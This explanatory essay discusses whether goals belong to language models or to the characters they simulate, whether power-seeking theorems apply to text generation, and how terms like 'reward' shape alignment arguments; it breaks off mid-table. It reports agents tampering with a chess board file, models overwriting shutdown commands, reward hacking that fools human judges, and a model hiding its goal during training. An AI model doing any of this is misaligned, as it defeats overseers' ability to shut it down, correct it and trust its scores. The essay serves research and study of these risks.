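In 2022, a writer known as Janus argued that the network and the characters in its text are different kinds of thing. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the simulators framework. Janus compared the network to the laws of physics. A student sitting an exam obeys those laws, but a wrong answer is evidence about what the student knows, not about physics. Another student may get the question right under the same laws. Similarly, the network is a rule that turns each prefix into probabilities for the next token, and the characters develop according to that rule. Janus called the network a simulator and the characters simulacra.

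On this view, the seller and the buyer have opposed goals and the network has neither goal. It would just as readily continue a story in which the seller gives the bicycle away. The argument rests on pretraining, which scores each prediction against a real document and never scores the outcome of a negotiation. Pretraining therefore rewards accurate predictions of bargaining, including bad bargaining, so a better predictor needn't write better negotiators. Janus concluded that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of skill up to the limit of its own abilities.

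The comparison with physics has a weakness, and Janus acknowledged that laws and the things they govern play different roles in the two cases. A student's knowledge is stored in the student's brain, not in the laws of physics. But the seller's knowledge of bicycle prices and skill at bargaining are mostly in the network's parameters, which are supposed to correspond to the laws. The prompt supplies little more than a name and a lower limit, so one can't separate the character from the rule as cleanly as a student from the laws of physics.

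Janus saw no evidence for the extra hypothesis that the network is a single agent whose goal is to play every part well. One would expect such an agent to resist being switched off, for example, but pretraining doesn't encourage that, just as it doesn't encourage the network to produce easily predicted text.

### Role-play and the seller's lowest price

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, developed the idea into an account of chatbots. Their simulator consists of the pretrained network, the sampling loop and a user interface, and they hold that it has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. A character can appear to have them if the text portrays it convincingly. They compare the chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre, because it doesn't settle on a definite character in advance. At each point, many characters would fit the dialogue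 so far, and each new line rules some out.

Their example is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions and finally asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, so it can't have chosen one at the start.

The same test applies to the bicycle seller. Suppose the prompt doesn't give the seller's lowest price, and the user asks for it after the negotiation. If regenerated answers range from $180 to $230, the seller had no exact limit while bargaining. The seller may still have definitely wanted more money, since every version of the character does. A goal in a text can therefore be definite overall without having definite details. The model could fix the limit by writing it down in private reasoning before the first offer,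 because that reasoning would then be part of the prefix.

Shanahan and colleagues limit their discussion to models that have only been pretrained. They admit that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" once a chatbot can send emails or use other tools. If the product passes the seller's acceptance to a real buyer, the bicycle is sold whether or not the goal was authentic. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory could narrow the gap between role-play and real desires.

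### What training for action does to prediction

Unlike the laws of physics, a network's parameters can change because of a bad bargain, since reinforcement learning adjusts them according to how the network's completions score. Suppose real negotiations end at $220, $250 and $280 equally often, and a pretrained model reproduces these frequencies. A company then rewards the model for high prices until its negotiations end at $280 with probability 0.95 and at each of the other prices with probability 0.025. The table shows the average surprise at the final price, calculated as in the earlier toy example.

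| Model | On real negotiations | On its own negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| After training for high prices | 2.48 | 0.23 |

The trained model predicts its own text much better and everyone else's much worse. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in real models, including Llama 2 and OLMo. Versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback were worse than the pretrained versions at predicting web pages, scientific papers, news and even the kind of chat data that such training uses. Further training on each kind of text didn't close the gap.

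Li and colleagues also generated 100 completions for each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common run of ten words or word pieces appeared in 60% of the feedback-trained model's completions for a prompt. Longer passages recurred word for word and in the same order, with varied text between them. The pretrained models' completions had no such shared structure, even when the researchers adjusted the sampling to make the overall variety similar.

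The researchers suggest that the shared passages serve as a blueprint. To write a long, coherent answer, a model has to rely on what it will write later, so it keeps to a few fixed points. But the passages could also recur because answers containing them score well. Under the penalised objective, training raises the probability of every high-scoring completion, and if those completions share a sentence, that sentence will become common even if the model has no plan. Deciding between these explanations would take experiments like those on rhymes, which change a suspected plan and check whether the text changes.

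After this training, the network is no longer a neutral predictor of other people's text, but that doesn't settle whether the goals it now serves belong to the network or to a character.

### The Assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* for attributing goals to the character. Their account starts from the same observation as the simulator view. In one of their examples, a pretrained version of Claude continues a story about Linda, who wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. In the continuation, David secretly wants the job too and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the network has to model both people's aims. Marks and colleagues propose that later training refines one such character, the Assistant, and that users mainly deal with this character. They think it makes sense to attribute beliefs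 and goals to the Assistant even if it doesn't make sense to attribute them to the network.

Marks and colleagues' best evidence comes from training that has unexpectedly wide effects. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests also say, in unrelated conversations, that they want to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would write such code unasked, and a malicious one is an obvious candidate. When the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, the wider change doesn't occur, although the code is essentially the same. This difference is hard to explain if training only teaches a habit of writing certain tokens.

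Researchers have also looked for characters inside networks. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), they had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, such as analyst and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In Gemma 2 27B, four of several thousand possible directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. Reaching 70% took eight directions in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the main direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian, at the Assistant's end, to roles like ghost and demon. Moving a pretrained model's activations towards the Assistant's end made it favour helpful human characters, so part of this structure exists before a model is trained to be the Assistant.

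Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment that bears more directly on goals. Researchers found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model prefers a task. For the usual Assistant, activation along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an "evil" character, activation was high for phishing. The network apparently uses the same direction to represent the preferences of whichever character it is playing. This supports attributing goals to the character, though a preference between tasks is simpler than a goal that guides many steps.

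### Preferences outside the Assistant's lines

Suppose a company has trained a model to play the bicycle seller well. Someone could test whether the goal belongs to the seller character by having the model write the buyer's lines. If the buyer still bargains hard, the wish for a high price belongs to the seller. If the buyer keeps giving in, the wish extends beyond that character.

Marks and colleagues report a similar test. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the Assistant would have to solve a problem about dice, and if it landed tails, the Assistant would have to help poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The preference held across 50 versions of the test with different tasks and with the sides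 swapped, while the pretrained model typically gave both results about the same probability.

The Assistant's preferences therefore also affect text outside the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues see this as evidence that the model is no longer purely a predictor, but they give several possible explanations. The network may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. It may have learned to write stories in which the Assistant's preferences are satisfied. Or the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, including the user.

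They also report evidence against a strong version of the idea that the network has its own agenda and uses the Assistant as a mask. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file. If the network had a steady goal of its own, we might expect it to pursue that goal outside chats too, but there these models mostly behave like pretrained models.

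A goal could also lie in how the network switches between characters. In another of their examples, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Suppose developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice as a liar, or to play an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone asks about those Olympics. Bob's denial would be honest, but the user would still be deceived, and examining only the characters' aims would not reveal this.

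Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant accounts for all goal-directed behaviour. Networks trained from scratch to play Go become goal-directed without imitating any human character, so enough reinforcement learning could presumably do the same to a language model. They hadn't noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they think it might become so in future.

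### Beliefs and desires in a conversation

Philosophers have approached the question through beliefs and desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) look for internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence of representations. For instance, researchers trained a small network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could then read the contents of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. Models' behaviour in games also suggests planning, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider this evidence of dispositions to act inconclusive. They tend to look for representations in the network and for actions in the chatbot built on it. A desire involves both, so on their account any desire would presumably belong to the chatbot.

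Goldstein has since argued, with Harvey Lederman, for attributing beliefs and desires to the model as it runs in one conversation. The network as a whole behaves too differently across conversations for one set of desires to predict it. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein worries that talk of personas comes from a misguided search for a single set of beliefs and desires for the whole model. Their view suggests that when a chatbot writes the bicycle negotiation, the chatbot wants to give the user a convincing dialogue, and the seller and the buyer are fictional. This reading is sensible for a chatbot but less plausible for a pretrained model continuing a document, since the text may contain no assistant to have that desire.

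Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the question of whether language models have real desires by speaking of quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing the desire, whatever else is true of it. Chalmers attributes quasi-desires to a thread, the sequence of computation that carries one conversation forward, rather than to the hardware, because successive replies may come from different data centres and one processor may serve many users at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea with an online shopping cart, which is a single lasting thing for the customer even though computers around the world maintain it.

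Chalmers has also promoted propositional interpretability, which aims to find out what attitudes a model has. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* explains that researchers often do this by looking for internal representations that could constitute beliefs, desires and intentions. The thread would still be what has these attitudes, but the evidence for them would come from inside the network.

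Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion, because separate computations produce the replies and only a transcript connects them. If a patient sees a new doctor at every appointment, detailed notes don't turn the doctors into one person. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, answer that two copies of the same network are unlike two doctors, because the copies would respond identically to the same notes. They also locate the character's beliefs and desires in the exchange between the user and the model, where each models the other, as players do in a role-playing game. This account fits a negotiation in which a person plays the buyer better than one in which the model writes both sides. In the second case, the user contributes only the opening request, yet the seller may bargain in exactly the same words.

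Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that both the transcript and the cached keys and values connect the replies. The cache carries forward information such as the plan to end a line with "rabbit". They tested this on a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to adopt a character they call Aura, which claims to be conscious. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times they asked who it was. After they shifted the cached vectors for its earlier replies towards the Assistant, without changing the text, it called itself a language model every time. This shows that the network uses its earlier activations to continue a character. It doesn't make the prefix an incomplete state, because the prefix normally determines the cache.

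A different network can't use the old cache, so it has to process the transcript from the start and may arrive at a different plan. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the virtual instance (one model running in one conversation) to Chalmers's thread. They also take two other candidates seriously. An instance-persona is the part of a virtual instance in which one character is active. A model-persona is the machinery in one model that produces a given character, wherever that character appears.

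Two conversations show how these candidates differ. In one, a model drifts from playing the Assistant to playing Aura. In the other, the same model starts out playing the Assistant, but the company replaces it halfway through with a different model that also plays the Assistant.

| Bearer | Number when the character changes | Number when the model changes | Different bearers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
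| Model | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Thread | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Virtual instance | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Instance-persona | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Model-persona | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the Assistant was trying to sell a bicycle before the drift to Aura, and Aura loses interest. If the goal belonged to the virtual instance, that instance has given it up. If it belonged to the instance-persona, the seller is gone and Aura never had the goal. Beckmann and Butlin recognise a difficulty with the second description, because Aura starts with access to everything the Assistant represented earlier in the conversation.

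Asking the model won't settle which description is right, because training can change its answer. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models to use "I" for five things: the weights, a single instance, the whole model family, a goal and a set of preferences.

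## Do theorems about power-seeking apply to a tree of texts?

Staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping options open would help with almost any goal, so capable systems with very different goals might all do these things. This argument about AI risk, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, doesn't depend on which part of a system has the goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of it into theorems about MDPs. Text generation is an MDP, so the theorems may seem to apply to language models.

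### What the theorems prove

One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man, where the player moves through a maze and dies on meeting a ghost. Suppose that going left leads straight into a ghost and going right doesn't. If the rules stay the same but an arbitrary reward for each state replaces the usual score, the best policy for most such rewards is to go right. Dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while surviving leaves thousands of other states in reach, and the best state is probably one of them.

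In these theorems, "most" refers to permutations of a reward function, which are all the ways of shuffling its numbers among the states. For any reward function, the comparison is between the number of permutations that make one action optimal and the number that make another action optimal.

The first main result is about keeping options open. Suppose the futures available after action A include a copy of those available after action B, with only the names of the states changed, and the agent can reach these futures only through A or B. Then at least as many permutations favour A as favour B. The second result is that, for most permutations, policies that maximise average reward over an endless run don't end up in a given end state if others are available. Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, and conclude that such policies tend to avoid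 it.

Both results require a finite number of states and actions, an agent that sees the whole state, a reward that depends on the state, and an optimal policy. The power of a state is roughly how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible rewards:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*_R is the value of the state under the best policy for the reward R, and γ is the discount. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the state it is in, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, a state from which the agent can choose among n end states has power n/(n + 1).

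### Counting completions

Turner and colleagues don't apply their theorems to text, so this illustration with the toy model is not theirs. It treats each of the seven completions as a terminal state, with the completion's score as its reward. The average reward over an endless run is therefore the score of the completion reached. If the scores are independent random numbers from the same continuous distribution, each completion is equally likely to have the highest score. The table also covers two variants, one that allows up to ten ordinary tokens and one with no stop token, where every completion has exactly ten.

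| | Up to two tokens | Up to ten tokens | Exactly ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of completions | 7 | 2,047 | 1,024 |
| Chance that stopping at once is best | 1/7 | 1/2,047 | not available |
| Chance that starting with a is best | 3/7 | 1,023/2,047 | 1/2 |
| Chance that starting with b is best | 3/7 | 1,023/2,047 | 1/2 |

Permutations give the same figures. Seven different scores can go to the seven completions in 5,040 ways, and 720 of these give the empty text the highest score. The figures change when scores tie. The earlier reward gives 1 to the four completions that contain a b, and there are 35 ways to choose four completions from seven. Stopping at once is among the best options in 20 of them, and starting with a is among the best in 34.

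When the length is fixed, each first token leads to the same number of texts, so there is no reason to prefer one first token over another. When the model can stop early, it tends only to avoid stopping. With a limit of ten tokens, the best text is nine tokens long on average, because most of the possible texts are long. The theorem would therefore predict that the model writes long texts, if people assigned scores to texts at random.

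In the original toy example, the empty prefix has power 7/8. Power falls to 3/4 after an "a" and to 1/2 once the text is finished. In a prefix tree, power can never rise, because later tokens can't bring back texts that earlier ones ruled out.

### Ending a text is not shutdown

The figure of 1/2,047 does not show that a language model would resist being switched off. Every completion ends in a terminal state, whether it has ten tokens or none. The stop token is also the model's own action, and the program can start another run with the same parameters afterwards.

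Switching the model off would be an operator's action. Suppose an operator interrupts the ten-token version with probability 0.1 before each token, and an interrupted text scores 0. No token changes that probability, so the model cannot resist. The best policy can adapt only by writing less, since a ten-token text now has a 35% chance of being finished (0.9¹⁰).

The calculation also counts texts, not resources. None of the 1,023 completions that start with "a" gives the model money or computing power. Thorstad (2026) makes a related objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, using an example called Dreamland. The example replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most permutations favour entering it.

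Thorstad thinks there are two possibilities. If most agents would enter Dreamland, engineers could prevent the danger by providing one. If a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, then counting states predicts its behavior poorly. The second possibility seems more plausible for text. A thousand paraphrases of a refusal are a thousand end states, but a sensible scorer gives them nearly the same score.

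Some readers of Turner's work suspected that the results depend on how one chooses to define the states. Suppose a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, different sequences of actions never lead to the same state, so the diagram becomes a tree and every state has the same power. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner replies that the agent's inputs, its available actions and the task determine the MDP, so the choice isn't free. By that standard, the prefix tree is the right MDP for a model that only writes text, because the model reads its transcript, while the student never reads the blog.

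The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model weakens the tendency further. The best policy under the penalty weights each completion by its reference probability, so many unlikely texts can together count for less than one likely text. Suppose the reference model for the ten-token version still stops with probability 0.2 at each step, and the designers give a reward of 1 to just one completion. Without a penalty, stopping at once is optimal for only one of the 2,047 possible choices of rewarded completion. With the penalty at β = 0.5, the best policy stops at once with a probability of about 0.2 on average over those choices, almost the same as the reference model. If β were much smaller, the reward would dominate again.

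### Rewards over whole histories

In 2021, Turner extended the theorems beyond MDPs and found that the tendency depends heavily on what the agent's utility function can distinguish. In one example, an agent sees a grid of black and white pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and its later moves don't affect what it sees. The table gives the results for a grid of four pixels.

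| Utility depends on | Futures after dying | Futures after surviving | Share of permutations for which surviving is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final image and whether the agent is alive | 1 | 16 | At least 16/17 |
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | About 3 × 10²⁹ | All but about one in 3 × 10²⁹, or more |
| The whole sequence of images and actions | About 3 × 10²⁹ | About 3 × 10²⁹ | No tendency either way |

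In the last row, the dead agent still chooses an action at every step, and the utility function can assign different values to any two sequences of actions. Dying therefore leaves as many possible futures as surviving does. The argument requires a deterministic environment and the same number of actions at each step. Turner expected a similar result in random environments but didn't prove it.

A completion's score depends on the whole sequence of actions, which seems to put text in the last row. The toy still tends not to stop, because its record ends at the stop token. If it kept drawing tokens after stopping, and the score could depend on these hidden tokens, there would be nine sequences of two draws, three for each first token, and the tendency would disappear. So even the mild preference for longer texts depends on where the program ends its record.

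A critic objected that this proves too much, since it would imply that adding a log of the agent's actions to any environment removes the agent's reasons for avoiding shutdown. Turner answered that rewards which ignore the log still favour survival, but are a small and highly structured subset of the possible rewards over the enlarged states. These positions are compatible. A count over all possible rewards is of little use unless the rewards people actually use resemble a typical one, and people rarely reward an agent for an arbitrary sequence of keystrokes. They tend to use simple rewards, but giving those more weight doesn't automatically restore the theorem. Describing a permutation takes information, so the shuffled version of a simple reward may be complicated.

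The two also discussed a chatbot whose reward is the money its customers pay. Turner argued that if the states are only texts, the chatbot adds one string after another, and nothing in the world can limit which strings it may write. The critic wanted the state to include the world, where some string might manipulate a customer into giving the chatbot control of other computers. If that string brought in the most money, an optimal policy would write it. This argument is about one particular reward, so it doesn't depend on a theorem about most rewards. It works only if the model is capable of finding such a string and training makes the model look for it.

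### Agents with files, money and permissions

For an agent with tools, the state includes things outside the text, as in the POMDP for a coding agent. Different sequences of actions can then have the same result outside the text. For example, editing two files in either order leaves the same files. The agent can also gain options, for instance by obtaining a password or a larger budget.

Suppose an agent controls three on–off settings on a server, and a supervisor's script is about to end its access. If the agent lets the script run, the settings stay as they are, so there is one end state. If it disables the script, it can leave the settings in any of eight combinations. With random rewards on these nine end states, disabling the script is optimal with probability 8/9. Unlike in the prefix tree, the agent's own action here determines whether it can keep acting. Money is similar, since an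 agent with $100 can usually buy anything an agent with $10 can, and more. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts resources, information and cognitive enhancement as ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals.

The tendency shows up in chess. When researchers gave a chess program random scores for positions, versions that looked further ahead consistently beat those that looked less far. They tended to choose moves that left their own pieces more mobile, because a branch with more positions is more likely to contain a very high score, and mobility also helps win games. A chess opponent can take away a player's moves, but nothing in a single completion can take tokens away from a model.

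Tests of language models for power-seeking mostly involve this kind of control over something outside the text. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes agents that sometimes altered the board file to beat a strong chess program, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play. In another test, models were asked to shut themselves down midway through a series of maths problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even after explicit instructions not to. This is shutdown avoidance in the theorem's sense, but the theorem isn't needed to explain it. The models had a task, and being shut down would have prevented them from finishing it.

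The original theorems assume that an agent observes its whole environment, but agents with tools see only part of theirs. Turner's later version doesn't need full observation, because it covers any choice among finite sets of outcomes or lotteries over outcomes. It still needs the right symmetry, which is missing if one action leads to lotteries over two equally likely outcomes and another to lotteries over three, because no renaming of outcomes turns one into the other.

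Having more options isn't always worth the effort, either. Suppose an agent can reach two end states with its present permissions and a third only with administrator rights, which take an extra step to obtain. With random rewards, the third is best only a third of the time, so for most rewards the agent shouldn't seek those rights. Turner and colleagues give a similar case in an appendix, where the action that leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3.

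Keeping options open is also different from taking power from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they say they don't yet formally understand when this would happen. Thorstad points out that power in their sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent that wanted to help people would also need. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. In the server example, the agent gains eight end states by disabling one script, and it would need another reason to interfere with anything else.

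### From optimal policies to trained ones

Applying the theorems to an actual agent would require showing that training produces a policy close to optimal for a reward of the relevant kind. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to specify a good reward rather than pick one at random.

On the second point, Thorstad argues that counting permutations doesn't tell us how likely training is to produce an agent that avoids shutdown. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a value function that favours robbery, but this doesn't mean the person could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions would increase the number of permutations that favour crime without making crime any more likely. Whether an agent avoids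 shutdown depends on the training data and what the agent learns from them. Thorstad is fairly confident that a very intelligent agent would learn good values from imperfect training, which is a substantial assumption.

Turner has since become a sharp critic of this use of the theorems. Turner still considers them mathematically correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, and regrets the thousands of hours misdirected to them. The main objection is that they treat a reward function as the agent's goal. In policy-gradient training, the reward only controls how strongly each sample changes the network, and the network need not come to represent the reward or try to increase it. Turner's follow-up work shifted from optimal policies to how easily changes to a system's parameters can redirect its decisions.

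Some researchers thought this went too far. One reply was that systems such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, search through possible continuations before each move. With enough search, they choose moves that lead to actual wins, even where the network's estimates are wrong. Turner answered that much of AlphaZero's skill lies in the trained network, and that the whole system may aim at something that merely coincided with reward in training. Another reply was that a policy shaped by reward and a policy that aims at reward may differ only in capability. A sufficiently capable policy would get more reward if it could work out what brings reward in each new situation, so training would favour that ability.

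The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Turner mainly criticized the idea that pretraining plus a little reinforcement learning would produce a scheming model, and explicitly excluded systems that developers train to be autonomous agents. When asked about very long training on outcomes in rich environments, Turner agreed that it could be a very bad idea, since training for agency might well produce agency.

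In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for such an effect in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model whose developers released versions from many stages of training. They gave 16 of these versions the same 76 scenarios, on topics such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether each answer expressed this kind of reasoning.

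| Stage of training | Share of answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After DPO | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Most of the rise came from DPO, before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 may be partly noise, since the nearest tested versions on either side scored 34.2% and 38.2%. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at the peak, compared with 88% for the final model. The later fall is clearer, and a larger model in the same family also saw its score fall, from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end.

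Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct maths and code give a model little direct incentive to gather resources or avoid shutdown. This is expected if the reward depends only on a finished answer, because the model gains nothing from power outside the text. But they limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it reaches a decision. In the scenarios, the model described what it would do, so the falling rate may not carry over to an agent that could disable a real shutdown script.

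## How have these words shaped arguments about alignment?

"Power-seeking" is a vivid name for a result about counting permutations, and a reader may remember the name better than the proof. AI researchers have long worried about such names. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained that researchers misled themselves by calling parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL. In ordinary programming, naming a part after its purpose is useful because the programmer knows how to achieve it. But nobody knew how to make a program understand anything, so a researcher who called the main loop UNDERSTAND was assuming what the program was supposed to demonstrate.

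McDermott's remedy was to call the loop G0034 and then try to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. Another option was to give the loop a name that describes what it visibly does, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER.

If we call the reward in the token-level MDP a score and the policy a table of next-token probabilities, every calculation about this toy model gives the same answer. But we can no longer infer "the model wants this reward" from "the model was trained on this reward", because that inference relied on the everyday meaning of "reward".

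### Turner's list of suspect words

Turner, whose theorems about power-seeking appeared in the previous section, took up McDermott's warning in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024). The post lists terms that Turner thinks have distorted arguments about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The terms include "utility", "power-seeking" and even "training". Turner has proposed replacements for three of the most common terms.

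| Usual word | What it suggests | Turner's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Something pleasant that the system will want | Reinforcement |
| Agent | A system with a will of its own, which makes plans | Policy |
| Optimal policy | A policy that is good and clever | Reinforcement-maximising policy |

Reinforcement learning researchers were already calling policies "agents" in 1995, long before anyone trained large neural networks this way, so the name can't reflect a discovery about which training methods make networks plan. Turner compares using the name to a detective calling one of the suspects "the criminal" before investigating.

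Turner accepts that some of these terms are useful and mainly asks people to replace them in their own thinking. But in the same post, Turner also makes the much stronger claim that a lot of the case for AI accident risk comes down to subtle word games.

Several readers disputed this in the comments on *Dreams of AI alignment*. One agreed that the words are suggestive but said an argument that uses them can still be sound. Another said they use "expectation" to mean a weighted average, not a feeling of anticipation, and would rather not have to prove this every time. This reader suggested criticising arguments instead of vocabulary. If a word has led someone to a false conclusion, a critic should be able to show the mistake by substituting a neutral phrase. A third worried that precise substitutes, such as "trained by reinforcement learning" for "agent", give a false sense of understanding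 because they don't capture what people were trying to describe.

The second reader's suggestion is a fair test, and we can apply it to three common arguments.

### Will a model seek reward?

According to the first argument, reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise reward, so a sufficiently capable model will try to get as much reward as it can, if necessary by taking control of whatever calculates the reward. The argument depends on the word "reward", which in ordinary English means something that the recipient is glad to have.

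Turner's objection, mentioned in the previous section, is that reward shapes a policy without becoming what the policy seeks. In the simplest policy-gradient training, each sampled completion changes the network's parameters by:

step size × R(x, y) × ∇log π(y ∣ x)

Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the step size. The reward is a number in the training program, and the network doesn't usually receive it as an input. The update strengthens whatever computation produced a high-scoring completion, whether or not that computation involved scores.

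Suppose the toy model has been rewarded for texts that contain a b, and training has raised its chance of starting with b to 90%. The designers then reverse the scoring, so that only texts without a b score 1. The model will still start with b 90% of the time until new updates change it. By contrast, a system that chose tokens by predicting their scores would switch as soon as its predictions changed.

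In English, it is easy to confuse being optimised for a reward, being optimal for it, and optimising for it. The toy is optimised for the original reward, and a version that always wrote a b would be optimal for it. Neither is optimising for the reward, in the sense of choosing tokens because of the score they will bring.

Some systems choose their actions based on predicted reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes one such agent, PlaNet, which uses three learned models. One estimates the current state from past observations and actions, another predicts the next state, and the third predicts the reward. Before acting, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts the states and total reward each would produce, and uses these predictions to refine its plan.

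Defenders of the older arguments point out that those arguments were made with such systems in mind. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes learning algorithms that gradually build an evaluation function, and AlphaGo, a famous system from the following years, searched for moves that its learned estimates rated highly. Developers have mostly trained large language models with policy gradients instead. But a product that sends the highest-scoring of several replies, like the bicycle seller's, is closer to PlaNet, because the program around the network selects for predicted reward even if nothing inside the network does.

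Even PlaNet chooses actions to maximise the output of a learned reward model, which may differ from the reward its designers specified. Ngo and colleagues conclude that if the reward model is wrong, improving the system's predictions of future states can make its behaviour worse, because it will plan more competently for the wrong outcome.

In neutral terms, the argument is that training makes high-scoring completions more likely, and some completions score highly because they fool the scorer or interfere with it. Training will therefore make those more likely too, provided that the model sometimes produces them. In a later version of the paper, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) give the example of a simulated robot claw that people were training to grab a ball. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the ball. Human judges rewarded this because the claw appeared to be holding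 the ball, which explains what it learned without assuming that it wanted anything.

The word "optimal" obscures an important condition, which is that the model must sometimes produce such completions. Suppose a model would tamper with its scorer in one completion out of a million, and a training run samples 100,000 completions. The run has about a 10% chance of including any tampering. If it includes none, training can't directly reinforce tampering, however high the score would have been. Training might still reinforce it indirectly, since reward hacking learned on some tasks can spread to others.

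In a more ambitious version of the argument, the network learns a general procedure of working out what will score highly and then doing it. This procedure would work on almost any task, so training would favour it if it appeared. In the comments on *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner said that a well-known argument of this kind, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, depends heavily on the word "reward". Turner thinks that without the word, it is harder to justify singling out particular hypotheses about what a model will pursue. Another commenter replied that the argument would be just as strong if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". The hypothesis is still coherent after this substitution, but it no longer seems to follow from the way training works, so it needs evidence of its own.

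### Will a model protect its goal?

The second argument is that a model with the wrong goal will resist correction, because a model that loses its goal is unlikely to achieve it. This argument depends on what "goal" means. Ngo and colleagues make it unusually carefully, specifying what a network would have to contain to count as having a goal.

- It represents outcomes, meaning high-level features of its environment that its behaviour could influence.
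- It represents predictions about which plans would lead to which outcomes.
- It regularly relies on both when it acts, picking whatever it expects to bring about certain favoured outcomes, which are its goals.

Ngo and colleagues write about outcomes that a model favours. One could give these outcomes an arbitrary name, such as G0034, and still look for them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan to end a line with "rabbit" partly fits this description, but a rhyme is a much smaller outcome than Ngo and colleagues have in mind.

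Ngo and colleagues also describe a game in which an agent earned reward by opening boxes, each of which required a key. In training, there were more boxes than keys. When the researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it collected many keys it could not use. Ngo and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent skilfully pursued something other than the intended goal. Described without the word "goal", the agent kept collecting keys where this no longer led to reward, which could also be a habit. Researchers could test this by blocking the usual route to a key and checking whether the agent finds another route.

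The argument about protecting a goal concerns a network that favours an outcome its trainers don't want. Suppose 100 training episodes remain, after which the company will use the network in 1,000 more episodes without updating it. In each episode, the network can either bring about its favoured outcome, which gets a low score, or write what scores well. Suppose also that a single low score would make training remove the tendency.

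| What the network takes into account | What it does in training | Times it brings about its favoured outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Only the current episode | Acts on its preference at once, and training changes it | 1 |
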